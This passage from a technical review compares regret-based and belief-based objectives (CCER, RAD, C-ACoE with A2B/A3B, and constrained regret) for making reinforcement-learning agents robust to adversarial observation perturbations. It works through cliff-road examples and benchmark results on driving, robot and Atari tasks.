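Belaire and colleagues give three reasons why an agent can't minimise the largest regret directly. One is that there can be infinitely many attackers. Checking only certain kinds would leave the agent vulnerable to unfamiliar ones, as adversarial training does.

Another obstacle is that minimax regret lacks optimal substructure, the property that the best solution to a whole problem contains the best solutions to its later parts. Suppose that after the correct turn on the cliff road, the agent can follow plan A, which always gives a reward of 10, or plan B, which gives 0 without an attack and −1 with one. From that point on, A's regret is 0 and B's is 1. But at the fork, an attack can still cause the crash, which has a reward of −100, so the regret is 110 with plan A and 100 with plan B. Minimising regret from the fork therefore means choosing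 B, even though B has lower reward and higher regret than A after the turn. Q-learning builds its solution backwards from the best later choices, so it is not valid for this objective.

The last obstacle arises with policy-gradient methods such as PPO, which adjust the policy directly to improve the objective. Computing that adjustment for regret would require simulating a combinatorial number of attacked trajectories.

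### Adding up reward gaps

Belaire and colleagues replace exact regret with an approximation, Cumulative Contradictory Expected Regret (CCER). They call it contradictory because the best action for the observed state may contradict the best action for the true state.

Subtracting the equation for the attacked value from the equation for the clean value shows what the approximation changes. With $a_t=\pi(z_t)$,

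$$\delta_{\pi,\nu}(z_t)=R(z_t,a_t)-R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}\big[V_\pi(z_{t+1})\big]-\mathbb{E}\big[V_{\pi,\nu}(z_{t+1})\big]\Big)$$

The two rewards belong to the same action in two different states. The two expectations describe different futures, one that follows from the observed state and one that follows from the true state. CCER replaces $R(s_t,a_t)$ with the lowest reward the action could earn anywhere in the neighbourhood, so no particular attacker remains in the formula. It also lets both futures continue from the state that would follow the observed one:

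$$\delta_{\text{CCER}}^{\pi}(z_t)=R(z_t,a_t)-\min_{s\in B(z_t)}R(s,a_t)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z_{t+1}\sim p(\cdot\mid z_t,a_t)}\big[\delta_{\text{CCER}}^{\pi}(z_{t+1})\big]$$

The reward gap is never negative, because $z_t$ belongs to its own neighbourhood. The gap depends only on the current observation and action, so minimising CCER means solving an ordinary Markov decision process where the reward for each action is the negative of its gap.

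CCER has optimal substructure. Once the agent has chosen its action at step $t$, later choices don't affect that step's gap or the probabilities of the next state, so the total is lowest when the CCER of the remaining steps is lowest. This argument fails for exact regret because the two futures it compares start from different states.

If the agent receives the cliff road's reward at the fork, CCER measures the danger correctly. Turning left gives a reward of 10 in the observed state and −100 in its mirror image, a gap of 110. The gap is 2 for the inland road and zero for the other two options.

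### When the damage comes a step later

CCER fails on a slightly changed version of the example. Suppose both turns at the fork on the cliff road give no immediate reward. The correct turn leads to a safe stretch that gives a reward of 10 on the next step, and the wrong turn leads to a ledge where the car crashes and receives −100. The safe stretch looks nothing like the ledge, and every state in its neighbourhood also gives a reward of 10.

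For exact regret, the clean value at the fork is $0+10\gamma$ and the worst-case value is $0-100\gamma$, so

$$10\gamma-(-100\gamma)=110\gamma$$

For CCER, the chosen turn pays zero in both mirror-image states, so the gap at the fork is zero. The clean transition then takes the agent to the safe stretch, where the gap is also zero:

$$(0-0)+\gamma\,(10-10)=0$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, exact regret is 108.9, but CCER is 0 because its formula takes the minimum over immediate rewards only and follows a trajectory that never visits the ledge. Subtracting a multiple of CCER therefore leaves the clean value unchanged, and the agent takes the cliff road whatever weight its designers give to CCER. The worst-attack Bellman operator accounts for this danger because it takes its minimum over long-term values.

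How much this matters depends on how soon the rewards reflect a mistake. Dense rewards arrive at almost every step, so some of the damage usually shows up at once. For example, a robot rewarded for forward speed may lose some reward as soon as it makes a wrong movement. Even then, CCER may capture only a small part of the loss. If the fork gave a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one, followed a step later by 9 or −99 respectively, CCER would be 2 and exact regret about 109. The problem is harder with sparse rewards. In Pong, the agent loses a point only after the ball has passed its paddle, which can be many frames after the decisive wrong move.

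CCER can also overestimate regret. If the cliff road has three forks in a row, each fork gives an immediate reward of 10 or −100, and a crash ends the trip, then the clean return is 30 and the worst-case return is −100, ignoring discounting. The exact regret is therefore 130. CCER adds 110 at every fork, for a total of 330, even though the car can crash only once.

The formula for lost return at the start of the report has neither problem. It counts the long-term value lost through each wrong action along the attacked trajectory. Using it would require attacked trajectories, which adversary-agnostic training avoids. Belaire and colleagues say that their agent roughly avoids states where false observations have very different Q-values from the true state. Comparing Q-values would account for delayed damage, but CCER, as defined, compares immediate rewards.

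### RAD-DRN: a network that predicts regret

RAD-DRN is a DQN that predicts accumulated reward gaps instead of accumulated rewards, and it prefers the action with the lowest prediction. DRN stands for deep regret network. The agent plays clean episodes and sometimes acts at random to explore. At each step the program samples states near the observation, computes the reward gap for the chosen action and stores it. The network later learns from random batches of these records, with the target

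$$y_t=R(z_t,a_t)-\min_{s\in B(z_t)}R(s,a_t)+\gamma\min_{a'}\delta_{\text{CCER}}(z_{t+1},a')$$

The full training details are in *Regret-based Optimization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Belaire, Varakantham and colleagues, 2024), a longer version of the same work. The program samples 10 states within a budget of 3/255. Belaire and colleagues tried 2, 5, 10 and 20 samples and found 10 sufficient. They also report that changing the budget to 2/255 or 5/255 made little difference. Ten samples can easily miss the worst state in a large observation space, so the measured gap tends to be too small. Convex relaxation in WocaR-RL tends to overestimate the damage instead, since it may count actions that no attack could trigger.

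Belaire and colleagues recognise that a pure regret minimiser can be too cautious, especially in tasks with few dangerous states. They therefore train an ordinary DQN as well, and then a third network that decides which of the two to follow. The third network learns to maximise

$$\text{Util}(z,\pi)=V^\pi(z)-\beta\,\delta_{\text{CCER}}^\pi(z)$$

It trains for 500 clean episodes. The constant $\beta$ sets the degree of caution and would play the same role as $w$ if CCER were exact regret.

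Results for an early version of the method show the benefit of the extra network. In a simulated motorway merge without an attacker, the regret network alone scored 11.02, an ordinary DQN scored 14.83, and the combined agent scored 14.86.

The combined agent can take only the action with the highest clean value or the action with the lowest CCER. Belaire and colleagues impose this restriction to rule out actions that are second-best on both measures, such as the inland road. With $\beta=0.1$, the inland road has the highest utility of the four options, 7.8, but the agent can never choose it because the cliff road has a higher clean value and the fenced road has a lower CCER. The fenced road also ties with staying at home on CCER. If the regret network breaks the tie by selecting staying at home, the third network can choose only between that, with a utility of 0, and the cliff road, with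 a utility of −1.

### RAD-PPO: regret as a negative advantage

RAD-PPO brings CCER into PPO's update. Belaire and colleagues show that the gradient of CCER has the same form as the usual policy gradient, with accumulated regret in place of accumulated reward. They then define an advantage for each action:

$$A^{\text{CCER}}(z,a)=-\big[\delta_{\text{CCER}}(z,a)-\delta_{\text{CCER}}(z)\big]$$

The second term is the average CCER under the current policy. Because of the minus sign, actions with less regret than average have a positive advantage, so training makes them more likely. Suppose an agent picks each of the four options a quarter of the time. Its average CCER is 28, so the advantage is −82 for the cliff road, 26 for the inland road, and 28 for both the fenced road and staying at home. Training on this advantage alone would move the policy away from the cliff road but would not distinguish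 between the fenced road and staying at home.

The program also needs the reward that an action would have produced in neighbouring states the agent didn't visit. RAD-PPO estimates the lowest such reward with an attached DQN. A DQN normally predicts long-term value, and a gap between long-term values would include delayed damage, but Belaire and colleagues describe this DQN's output as a minimum reward.

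### RAD-CHT: regret against a hierarchy of attackers

RAD-CHT, which is not adversary-agnostic, draws on cognitive hierarchy theory, a model from behavioural economics in which a player assumes that the others reason at lower levels than its own. Here the players are agents and attackers. An attacker at level $k$ trains to minimise the average return of a weighted mixture of agents from different levels. The defending agent then learns a low-regret response to a distribution of capable attackers.

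Belaire and colleagues include RAD-CHT to show that regret can also guide methods that react to attackers. An agent trained this way can experience some delayed damage directly, because its attackers can cause crashes during training.

### Results on driving tasks

The first tests used four simulated driving tasks. One attack was PGD with a budget of 3/255, and the other was a learned attacker that chose among nearby observations. Each table cell gives the clean score followed by the lower of the two scores under attack.

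| Task | CARRL | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD-DRN | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 24.4 / 4.9 | 28.6 / 2.4 | 21.5 / 6.2 | 24.9 / 18.8 | 21.0 / 20.0 | 21.8 / 21.1 |
| Merging | 12.6 / 12.0 | 14.9 / 11.0 | 14.9 / 11.7 | 14.9 / 11.8 | 13.9 / 11.7 | 14.7 / 13.0 |
| Roundabout | 9.8 / 5.9 | 10.3 / 5.3 | 6.8 / 6.1 | 10.4 / 9.2 | 9.2 / 9.0 | 9.8 / 9.1 |
| Intersection | 8.0 / 7.5 | 10.0 / 2.4 | 10.0 / 3.3 | 10.0 / 9.7 | 9.9 / 9.6 | 4.5 / 4.5 |

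The regret agents withstood attacks far better than the other agents on the highway and at the roundabout. RADIAL had the best clean score on the highway but lost more than 90% of it under attack. In the merging task the differences were small, and CARRL did slightly better under attack than RAD-DRN and RAD-PPO.

RAD-CHT's result at the intersection illustrates the four-option problem. Attacks barely reduced the agent's reward, but even without an attack, that reward was less than half of RAD-DRN's.

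These tests were fairly gentle. The learned attackers trained for only 10,000 frames, and Belaire and colleagues limited them to attacking every second step because more frequent attacks made every agent fail. The results for the early version also include attackers trained against other agents. One trained against RADIAL reduced the combined regret agent's score to 10.4 in the merging task, below every attacked score in that row of the table. On the highway, the agent still scored 20.4 under the same kind of attack.

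### Results on robots and Atari games

On the simulated robots, the attacks were MAD with a budget of 0.15 and PGD with a budget of 5/255. Each cell again shows the clean score and the lower of the two attacked scores.

| Robot | RADIAL | WocaR-PPO | RAD-PPO | RAD-CHT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,737 / 2,401 | 3,136 / 1,510 | 3,473 / 2,783 | 3,506 / 2,910 |
| Half Cheetah | 4,724 / 3,911 | 3,993 / 3,475 | 4,426 / 4,022 | 4,230 / 3,934 |
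| Walker2d | 5,251 / 3,480 | 4,594 / 3,928 | 4,743 / 3,922 | 4,790 / 4,009 |

RAD-PPO lost less of its return than RADIAL on all three robots, though it started from a lower clean score. Its lead over RADIAL under attack on Half Cheetah was only 3%, and it tied with WocaR-PPO on Walker2d. The comparison may also be unfair to WocaR-PPO, because its clean score on Half Cheetah here is about a third below the 6,032 that Liang and colleagues reported.

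MAD and PGD are myopic attacks. In their later paper on beliefs about the true state, Belaire and colleagues tested the same methods against PA-AD, which learns to lower the total return. They trained the attacker for 500 episodes against each finished agent.

| Robot | RADIAL | WocaR-PPO | RAD-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 3,441 | 4,148 | 4,233 |
| Walker2d | 3,703 | 3,895 | 3,864 |
| Hopper | 2,288 | 2,387 | 2,403 |
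| Ant | 2,567 | 2,779 | 2,756 |

RAD-PPO and WocaR-PPO scored within about 2% of each other on every robot, and each led on two. We would expect roughly this result if both methods approximated the same objective with similar weights. These tasks also favour CCER, because the robots earn reward at every step. On this evidence, minimising regret works about as well as optimising the worst-case value on these tasks.

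On Atari games, the tests paired a learned attacker with PGD at 5/255.

| Game | RADIAL | WocaR | RAD-DRN | RAD-PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21 / 11 | 21 / 18.7 | 21 / 14 | 21 / 20.1 |
| Freeway | 33.2 / 24.0 | 31.2 / 19.8 | 33.2 / 27.7 | 33.0 / 29.0 |
| Bank Heist | 1,349 / 997 | 1,220 / 1,154 | 1,340 / 1,170 | 1,340 / 1,301 |
| Road Runner | 44,501 / 23,119 | 44,156 / 12,750 | 42,900 / 27,150 | 42,805 / 33,960 |

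RAD-PPO had the highest score under attack in every game. Part of its lead may come from PPO, since the RADIAL and WocaR agents here were DQNs. Without a defence, PPO scored 18,309 in Road Runner under the learned attacker, while a DQN scored 1,193. RAD-DRN is the fairer comparison, and it beat RADIAL and WocaR in three of the four games, though only narrowly in Bank Heist.

The exception was Pong, where RAD-DRN's score fell from 21 to 14 under both attacks. PGD didn't lower RADIAL's score and lowered WocaR's by only one point. Pong's sparse rewards are a plausible cause, because the reward gap is zero on nearly every frame, which leaves the regret network little to learn from. But RAD-PPO uses the same definition of CCER and scored at least 20.1, so sparse rewards can't fully explain the drop. The attached network may have helped RAD-PPO, or PPO may have learned a steadier way to play.

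The Atari attackers could act only once every five steps. The agent therefore has time to recover from a wrong move between attacks, which matters a great deal for an objective that treats each step's damage separately.

### Putting a limit on regret

A designer can avoid choosing a weight for regret by choosing a limit instead. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, maximise the clean return $J(\pi)$ on condition that the worst-case return $J(\pi^{\text{wc}})$ stays close to it:

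$$\max_\pi J(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le\Delta_{\max}$$

The left side of the condition is exact regret, averaged over starting states. With a limit of 5, the agent in the four-option example picks the inland road, and with a limit of 0 it picks the fenced road. It never stays at home while the fenced road is open, because the objective still maximises clean return. But if the cliff road is the only alternative to staying at home, any limit below 110 keeps the agent at home.

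To train such an agent, Andam and colleagues maximise $J(\pi)-\lambda\,(\text{regret}-\Delta_{\max})$, where the limit $\Delta_{\max}$ is a percentage of the current clean return. The weight $\lambda$ rises when regret exceeds the limit and falls when it doesn't. At any moment the agent is maximising value minus weighted regret, as in the identity above, but training sets the weight automatically.

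They also can't compute exact regret, so they use upper bounds on it. The bound behind one of their methods, RaC-Radial, is

$$J(\pi)-J(\pi^{\text{wc}})\le-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi,\;a\sim\pi^{\text{wc}}}\big[A^\pi(s,a)\big]+\alpha^A\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d^\pi}\big[D_{\text{TV}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^{\text{wc}})[s]\big]$$

where $d^\pi$ describes how often the agent visits each state in clean episodes. The first term is the long-term cost of the actions an attacker would trigger. At the fork with delayed damage, the wrong turn has an advantage of $-110\gamma$, so this term counts the full loss that CCER misses. The second term is a policy-smoothing penalty with a large constant $\alpha^A$, and it covers the chance that an attack takes the agent to states it doesn't normally visit. RaC-SA, a simpler method, bounds regret with smoothing alone.

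Andam and colleagues tested every agent against 2,328 learned attackers with different settings, far more than earlier studies used. RaC-SA's lowest average scores were 4,802 on Half Cheetah and 3,866 on Walker2d, compared with 3,796 and 401 for fixed-weight smoothing. On Hopper, RaC-SA scored 1,074, slightly below the 1,129 for fixed-weight smoothing, while RaC-Radial reached 1,487. Most of these gains probably come from a better-chosen weight, because RaC-SA and fixed-weight smoothing penalise the same thing.

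The limit was only a rough guide. RaC-Radial did best on Hopper with a tolerance of 20%, but it lost 43% of its clean score under the most damaging attacks. The constraint applies to discounted return, while the scores are undiscounted, and the implementation estimates some parts of the bound and drops others. A stricter tolerance could also make performance worse. On Half Cheetah, lowering it from 20% to 10% cut RaC-Radial's score under one kind of attack from 4,680 to 888.

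The same experiments cast doubt on whether a worst-case objective works well without smoothing. When Andam and colleagues trained with WocaR-RL's worst-case term alone, the lowest scores were −89 on Half Cheetah, 596 on Hopper and 185 on Walker2d. Adding a smoothing penalty raised them to 4,397, 1,151 and 4,444. Scores had fallen much less when Liang and colleagues removed smoothing from their own agents. The reasons for the difference are unclear, but the newer tests used more attackers and a wider variety of them.

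### Three principles for later methods

By 2026, Belaire had drawn three principles from this research. Designers should judge robustness over whole trajectories, not single actions. They should prepare agents for future attackers instead of training against one fixed kind of perturbation, and start from an accurate account of the problem's structure, because purely heuristic methods often fail when the application changes.

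CCER does not assume a particular attacker, so it suits preparing for future ones. It accounts for trajectories only partly, because it sums one-step reward gaps along the path the agent would follow if its observations were true. It also leaves out what the agent can infer about the true state. The minimum over the neighbourhood gives full weight to the worst state there, even if an attacker would have no reason to show the agent this observation in that state.

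## Minimising loss under beliefs about the true state

An objective less cautious than CCER would weight each nearby state by its probability. A belief gives a probability for every state the agent might be in, and these probabilities add up to 1.

### What an agent can infer from a false observation

Against an attacker with a fixed strategy, the agent faces a partially observable Markov decision process, in which earlier observations and actions are useful evidence about the state. The belief summarises all this evidence, and an agent that knows it needs nothing else from its history to act optimally. After the agent takes action $a$ and receives observation $o$, Bayes' rule updates its belief from $b$ to $b'$:

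$$b'(s')=\frac{P(o\mid s')\sum_s p(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{P(o\mid b,a)}$$

The sum predicts where the action has taken the agent. $P(o\mid s')$ is the probability that the attacker shows $o$ when the true state is $s'$, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose the two mirror-image states at the cliff road's fork are equally likely before the agent looks, and the attacker swaps the observations on 1% of trips. The agent should then assign a 1% probability to being in the mirror image of the state it sees, and turn as its observation suggests. If the attacker swapped the observations every time, the agent should be certain that it is in the mirror state and turn the other way. The right belief depends on the attacker's strategy, which a real agent doesn't know.

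In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) model defence as a game in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker then chooses the best attack on it. They prove that when the attacker can falsify observations, finding even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard in general, so no polynomial-time algorithm can do it unless P = NP. The attacker, by contrast, can compute the best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time.

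Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, track only which states are possible, which avoids guessing the attacker's strategy. Imagine an agent on a numbered line whose position readings may be off by one. A reading of 5 means it is at 4, 5 or 6. It moves one place right, so it is now at 5, 6 or 7. The next reading is 7, which means 6, 7 or 8, so only 6 and 7 remain possible. After another move right, it is at 7 or 8. A reading of 9 then leaves only 8, so the agent knows its position even though the reading is false.

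Sun and Zheng's agent takes the action with the highest worst-case Q-value over the states that remain possible. In large state spaces, a recurrent neural network supplies a sample of these states instead of an exact list. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* tested this approach in small environments with exact or guaranteed sets of possible states. In a continuous grid world, an agent that used its history scored 1.98 under an attack tailored to it. A similar agent that used only the latest observation scored −26.02, and ordinary Q-learning scored −20.75.

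History helped less on a five-by-five grid, where the attacker could report any adjacent cell. Even without an attacker, the agent could only narrow its position to between three and four cells on average, and it was so cautious that about 70% of its episodes reached the 1,000-step limit. Its average clean return was −687, compared with 7 for ordinary Q-learning. Sun and Zheng had left open whether an attacker could exploit the agent's belief. In later tests, attackers that could see the belief cut the agent's average return from −159 to −435.

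### ACoE and its cumulative approximation

Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2025), in *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, suggest that smoothing and worst-case methods fall short because neither accounts directly for partial observability. Their objective compares two values of the same policy. $V(s_o)$ is its clean value if the observed state $s_o$ is the true one. $U(b)$ is its value under attack when the true state follows the belief $b$. Adversarial Counterfactual Error is the difference:

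$$\text{ACoE}=V(s_o)-U(b)$$

If the belief puts all its weight on one state, this is the same quantity as the regret that RAD starts from.

Computing $U(b)$ exactly requires the transition probabilities and the attacker's strategy. Belaire and colleagues therefore minimise a cumulative version, C-ACoE. With $a$ for the action the policy takes, and $R(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)$ for the reward expected under the belief,

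$$\delta(s_o,b)=R(s_o,a)-R(b,a)+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[\delta(s_o',b')\big]$$

The next observation $s_o'$ and belief $b'$ come from the attacked process. CCER has a similar form, but it subtracts the lowest reward in the neighbourhood, whereas C-ACoE subtracts an average weighted by the belief.

Subtracting the equation for $U$ from the equation for $V$ shows what C-ACoE leaves out. The future in $V$ follows $p(\cdot\mid s_o,a)$, the next states that would result if the observation were true. The future in $U$ follows $P_o(\cdot\mid b,a)$, the next observations under attack. To merge the two into one recursion, C-ACoE drops this term at every step:

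$$\gamma\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p(\cdot\mid s_o,a)}\big[V(s')\big]-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P_o(\cdot\mid b,a)}\big[V(s')\big]\Big)$$

Let $K$ be the highest clean value of any state, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $\Xi$ be the largest total variation distance between the two distributions. The dropped term is then at most $\gamma K\Xi$ at each step, and adding up the discounted steps gives the theorem

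$$\big|V(s_o)-U(b)-\delta(s_o,b)\big|\le\frac{\gamma K\,\Xi}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma=0.99$, $K$ can be as large as 100, and the right side is then $9{,}900\,\Xi$. Two returns can't differ by more than 100 on this scale, so the bound is informative only if $\Xi$ is below about 0.01. In a deterministic simulator, different states usually lead to different next states, which makes $\Xi$ equal to 1.

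Belaire and colleagues note that total variation ignores how far apart outcomes lie, so they prove a second bound with the Wasserstein distance, which takes this into account. Suppose the clean value changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states, and the same action in two neighbouring states leads to next states at most $\xi$ apart. The remainder is then at most $\gamma L(\xi+\epsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. This is small when nearby states have similar values and lead to similar next states, as they often do for a walking robot but never do at the edge of a cliff.

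### Guessing which state the attacker started from

The agent still needs a belief, and it knows neither the transition probabilities nor the attacker. Belaire and colleagues construct one from the current observation by assuming that an attacker prefers false observations that change the agent's decision a lot. Their first construction, Adversary-Aware Belief Estimation (A2B), uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the policy's action probabilities:

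$$b(s)=\frac{e^{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi(s_o))}}{\sum_{s'\in N(s_o)}e^{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s')\,\|\,\pi(s_o))}}$$

Here $N(s_o)$ is the neighbourhood of the observation or, when states are continuous, a random sample of that neighbourhood. A state gets more weight the more the agent's behaviour there would differ from its behaviour at $s_o$.

At the cliff road's fork, a policy might make the apparently correct turn with probability 0.9 in the observed state and 0.1 in the mirror state. The divergence between the two is $0.8\ln 9\approx1.76$, so the mirror state's weight is $e^{1.76}\approx5.8$. The observed state has zero divergence from itself, so its weight is 1. The belief in the mirror state is therefore 5.8/6.8, or about 0.85. The apparently correct turn earns a reward of 10 in the observed state and −100 in the mirror state, so C-ACoE penalises it by $0.85\times110\approx94$. On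 the inland road, the same policy and belief give a penalty of only $0.85\times2\approx1.7$.

Belaire and colleagues subtract C-ACoE with a weight of $\lambda=0.2$. The apparently correct turn is then worth about −8.8 on the cliff road and 7.7 on the inland road, compared with 7 on the fenced road, so the agent has good reason to go inland.

However, A2B gives no prior weight to there being no attack. If attacks happened on 1% of trips, the correct belief in the mirror state would be 0.01 and the penalty 1.1, but A2B returns a belief of 0.85 whatever the attack rate. The error grows as the policy becomes more decisive. If the policy gives the apparently correct turn a probability of 0.99, the belief in the mirror state rises to 0.99. A fully deterministic policy would raise it to 1 and make the penalties 110 and 2, the same as under CCER. For a decisive agent at a two-state fork, A2B is therefore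 a worst-case objective, and only a small $\lambda$ protects against too much caution.

The belief also favours the wrong turn. An agent that is 85% sure it is in the mirror state should turn the other way, so C-ACoE gives that turn an error of −94, which counts as a bonus. At $\lambda=0.2$ the bonus is far too small to change the agent's choice, but at $\lambda$ above about 0.59 the agent would prefer that turn, which crashes when nobody is attacking. CCER can't give a turn a bonus, because its gaps are never negative.

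The second construction, Adversary-Attack-Aware Belief Estimation (A3B), also considers what else the attacker could have shown. For each candidate state $s$, a simulated PGD attack of 50 steps looks for the most disruptive false observation, $\nu(s)$. The candidate's score is

$$z(s)=\frac{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(s_o)\,\|\,\pi(s))}{D_{\text{KL}}(\pi(\nu(s))\,\|\,\pi(s))},\qquad b(s)\propto e^{z(s)}$$

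As in A2B, scaling makes the beliefs over the neighbourhood add up to 1. Suppose that showing $s_o$ in place of either of two states causes a divergence of 2. In the first state, that is the largest divergence the attacker can cause, so the state's score is 1. In the second, another false observation would cause a divergence of 8, so the score is 2/8, or 0.25. An attacker in the second state would probably have shown something else. The observed state scores 0, so the beliefs are 54% for the first state, 26% for the second and 20% for the observed state.

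The formula keeps these beliefs fairly even. If the simulated attack finds the largest divergence, every score lies between 0 and 1, so no state can have more than $e\approx2.7$ times the weight of another. At the cliff's fork, A3B gives the mirror state a belief of 0.73. If one of ten sampled states scores 1 and the other nine score 0, the first gets a belief of only 0.23, compared with 0.10 under equal weights. A3B is thus closer to a plain average over the neighbourhood than its description suggests.

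### The crash that C-ACoE misses

In the delayed-damage example, where the crash comes one step after the wrong turn, C-ACoE fails as CCER does. Both turns at the fork pay nothing at once, so the reward difference there is zero under any belief. On the next step, the agent is either on the safe stretch or on the ledge. The safe stretch and all its neighbours pay 10, and the ledge and its neighbours pay −100, so the observed and expected rewards agree in both places. C-ACoE is therefore

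$$(0-0)+\gamma\big[0.15\,(10-10)+0.85\,(-100+100)\big]=0$$

Unlike CCER, this calculation includes the ledge, but it compares the ledge with itself instead of with the safe stretch the agent expected to reach. With A2B's belief and $\gamma=0.99$, the true ACoE of the apparently correct turn is $110\times0.85\times0.99\approx93$.

The missing 93 is the term that C-ACoE drops. If the observation were true, the turn would certainly lead to the safe stretch, but under the belief it leads to the ledge with probability 0.85. The total variation distance between these outcomes is 0.85, and the discounted difference in expected clean value is 93.

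Belaire and colleagues describe the remainder as a structural difference in transitions that the defender cannot control, which is true only once the agent has reached the fork. Before then, the agent can control it by choosing another road, since delayed payoffs on the inland road would make the dropped term less than 2. The theorem does not reflect this choice because $\Xi$ is a maximum over all states, including those that a careful agent would never visit. When harm arrives late, the remainder is the most important part of the loss to include in an objective for choosing safer trajectories.

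### From belief to policy

The training algorithm, δ-PPO, adds a network for C-ACoE to PPO's policy and value networks. Each round has four steps.

1. The agent plays a batch of episodes with its current policy.
2. For each step of each episode, the program estimates the future reward and the future C-ACoE, $\hat\delta_t$. It also computes the usual advantage $\hat A_t$.
3. It replaces the advantage with $\hat A_t-\lambda\hat\delta_t$ and makes an ordinary PPO update.
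4. It trains the value network to predict the future rewards and the third network to predict the future C-ACoE.

RAD-PPO compares an action's regret with the policy's average regret in the same state. Belaire and colleagues tried a similar comparison and found it didn't help, so they subtract the accumulated error directly.

The version for discrete actions, δ-DQN, takes the action with the highest $Q-\lambda\delta$. Unlike RAD-DRN, it can pick an action that is second-best on both measures, such as the inland road. Neither version computes beliefs after training, and the policy then needs only the current observation. Sun and Zheng's agent, by contrast, has to update and search its set of possible states before every decision.

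On Half Cheetah, values of $\lambda$ near 0.2 gave almost the same results. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 lowered the clean score from 5,538 to 4,286 and the score under MAD from 4,986 to 4,021, so too much weight on the error hurt the agent even under attack. The number of sampled neighbours made almost no difference, as an agent that used two scored 4,981 under MAD and one that used ten scored 4,986. Belaire and colleagues attribute this to the exponential weighting, which favours extreme values. But two random samples will rarely include an extreme state, so the result may instead mean that the exact shape of the belief matters little on this robot. A comparison with equal weights would show more clearly how much the belief contributes. Belaire and colleagues also report that KL divergence worked better than Euclidean distance, other divergences or the minimum reward.

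### Results on robots, driving and Atari

The robot tests used MAD with a budget of 0.15 and PGD with a budget of 0.1. Each cell gives the clean score and the lower of the two attacked scores.

| Robot | Ordinary PPO | RAD-PPO | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 4,128 / 128 | 3,473 / 2,783 | 3,710 / 3,240 | 3,766 / 3,370 |
| Walker2d | 5,002 / 680 | 4,743 / 3,922 | 4,760 / 4,636 | 5,341 / 5,025 |
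| Half Cheetah | 5,794 / −27 | 4,426 / 4,022 | 5,192 / 4,722 | 5,538 / 4,986 |
| Ant | 5,620 / 1,288 | 4,780 / 3,647 | 5,511 / 3,824 | 5,580 / 4,071 |

On every robot, A3B scored higher than RAD-PPO both with and without an attack. Without an attack, its score was within 10% of ordinary PPO's, and on Walker2d it was higher. In recorded episodes of Half Cheetah, the ordinary PPO agent pushed itself along with only its back leg. The A3B agent used both legs, with a wider range of motion than the WocaR-PPO agent, whose gait was more stable.

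The next table shows the driving tasks and three Atari games in the same format.

| Task | RAD | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 21.0 / 20.0 | 24.8 / 20.8 | 23.8 / 22.6 |
| Merging | 13.9 / 11.7 | 14.9 / 12.9 | 14.9 / 14.9 |
| Roundabout | 9.2 / 9.0 | 10.5 / 10.0 | 10.5 / 10.2 |
| Intersection | 9.9 / 9.6 | 10.0 / 9.9 | 10.0 / 9.7 |
| Pong | 21 / 14 | 21 / 20.1 | 21 / 20.8 |
| Freeway | 33.2 / 27.7 | 33.2 / 30.1 | 33.2 / 31.0 |
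| Road Runner | 42,900 / 27,150 | 44,050 / 38,205 | 44,290 / 41,001 |

The largest gain was in Road Runner, where A3B lost 7% of its clean score and RAD lost 37%. In Bank Heist, A2B and A3B both scored 1,230 under MAD, compared with 1,170 for RAD. On the highway, A3B averaged 22.6 under PGD, with a standard deviation of 14.1, so some drives must have gone badly, and its lead over RAD there is uncertain.

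Many of the older methods' scores in this comparison match those in the regret paper, but the attack descriptions differ. The regret paper lists ordinary PPO's 18,309 in Road Runner under a learned attacker, while this comparison lists it under MAD. For RADIAL's 3,911 on Half Cheetah, the PGD budget is 5/255 in the regret paper and 0.1 here. Belaire and colleagues seem to have reused the older scores, so A2B and A3B may not have faced the same attacks as the older methods. If the new methods did face the larger PGD budget, the comparison understates their lead.

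PA-AD is a harder test. The next table adds A2B and A3B to the earlier comparison of WocaR-PPO and RAD-PPO under this attack.

| Robot | Better of WocaR-PPO and RAD-PPO | A2B | A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 4,233 | 4,393 | 4,478 |
| Walker2d | 3,895 | 3,997 | 4,931 |
| Hopper | 2,403 | 2,441 | 2,580 |
| Ant | 2,779 | 2,821 | 3,205 |

A2B was at most 4% ahead of the older methods, which fits the calculation at the cliff's fork, where its penalty is close to CCER's. A3B led by 27% on Walker2d, 15% on Ant and less than 8% on the other two, but it still lost 43% of its clean score on Ant and 31% on Hopper. Its lead on Ant and Hopper also depends on whose attackers are used. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) list WocaR-PPO at 3,164 on Ant and 2,579 on Hopper under their own PA-AD attackers, almost the same as A3B's scores here.

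A3B also performed well when the attacker exceeded the budget of 0.1 assumed in training. On Half Cheetah, it scored 4,907 under MAD at a budget of 0.2 and 3,896 at 0.3.

Adding memory helped only slightly. A version of A3B that used the last two observations and an LSTM raised the score under MAD from 4,986 to 5,002 on Half Cheetah and from 3,370 to 3,411 on Hopper. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with their length, so Belaire and colleagues kept the single-observation version. However, two observations are a very short history, so the result is weak evidence of what an agent could infer from a longer one.

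### What the method costs

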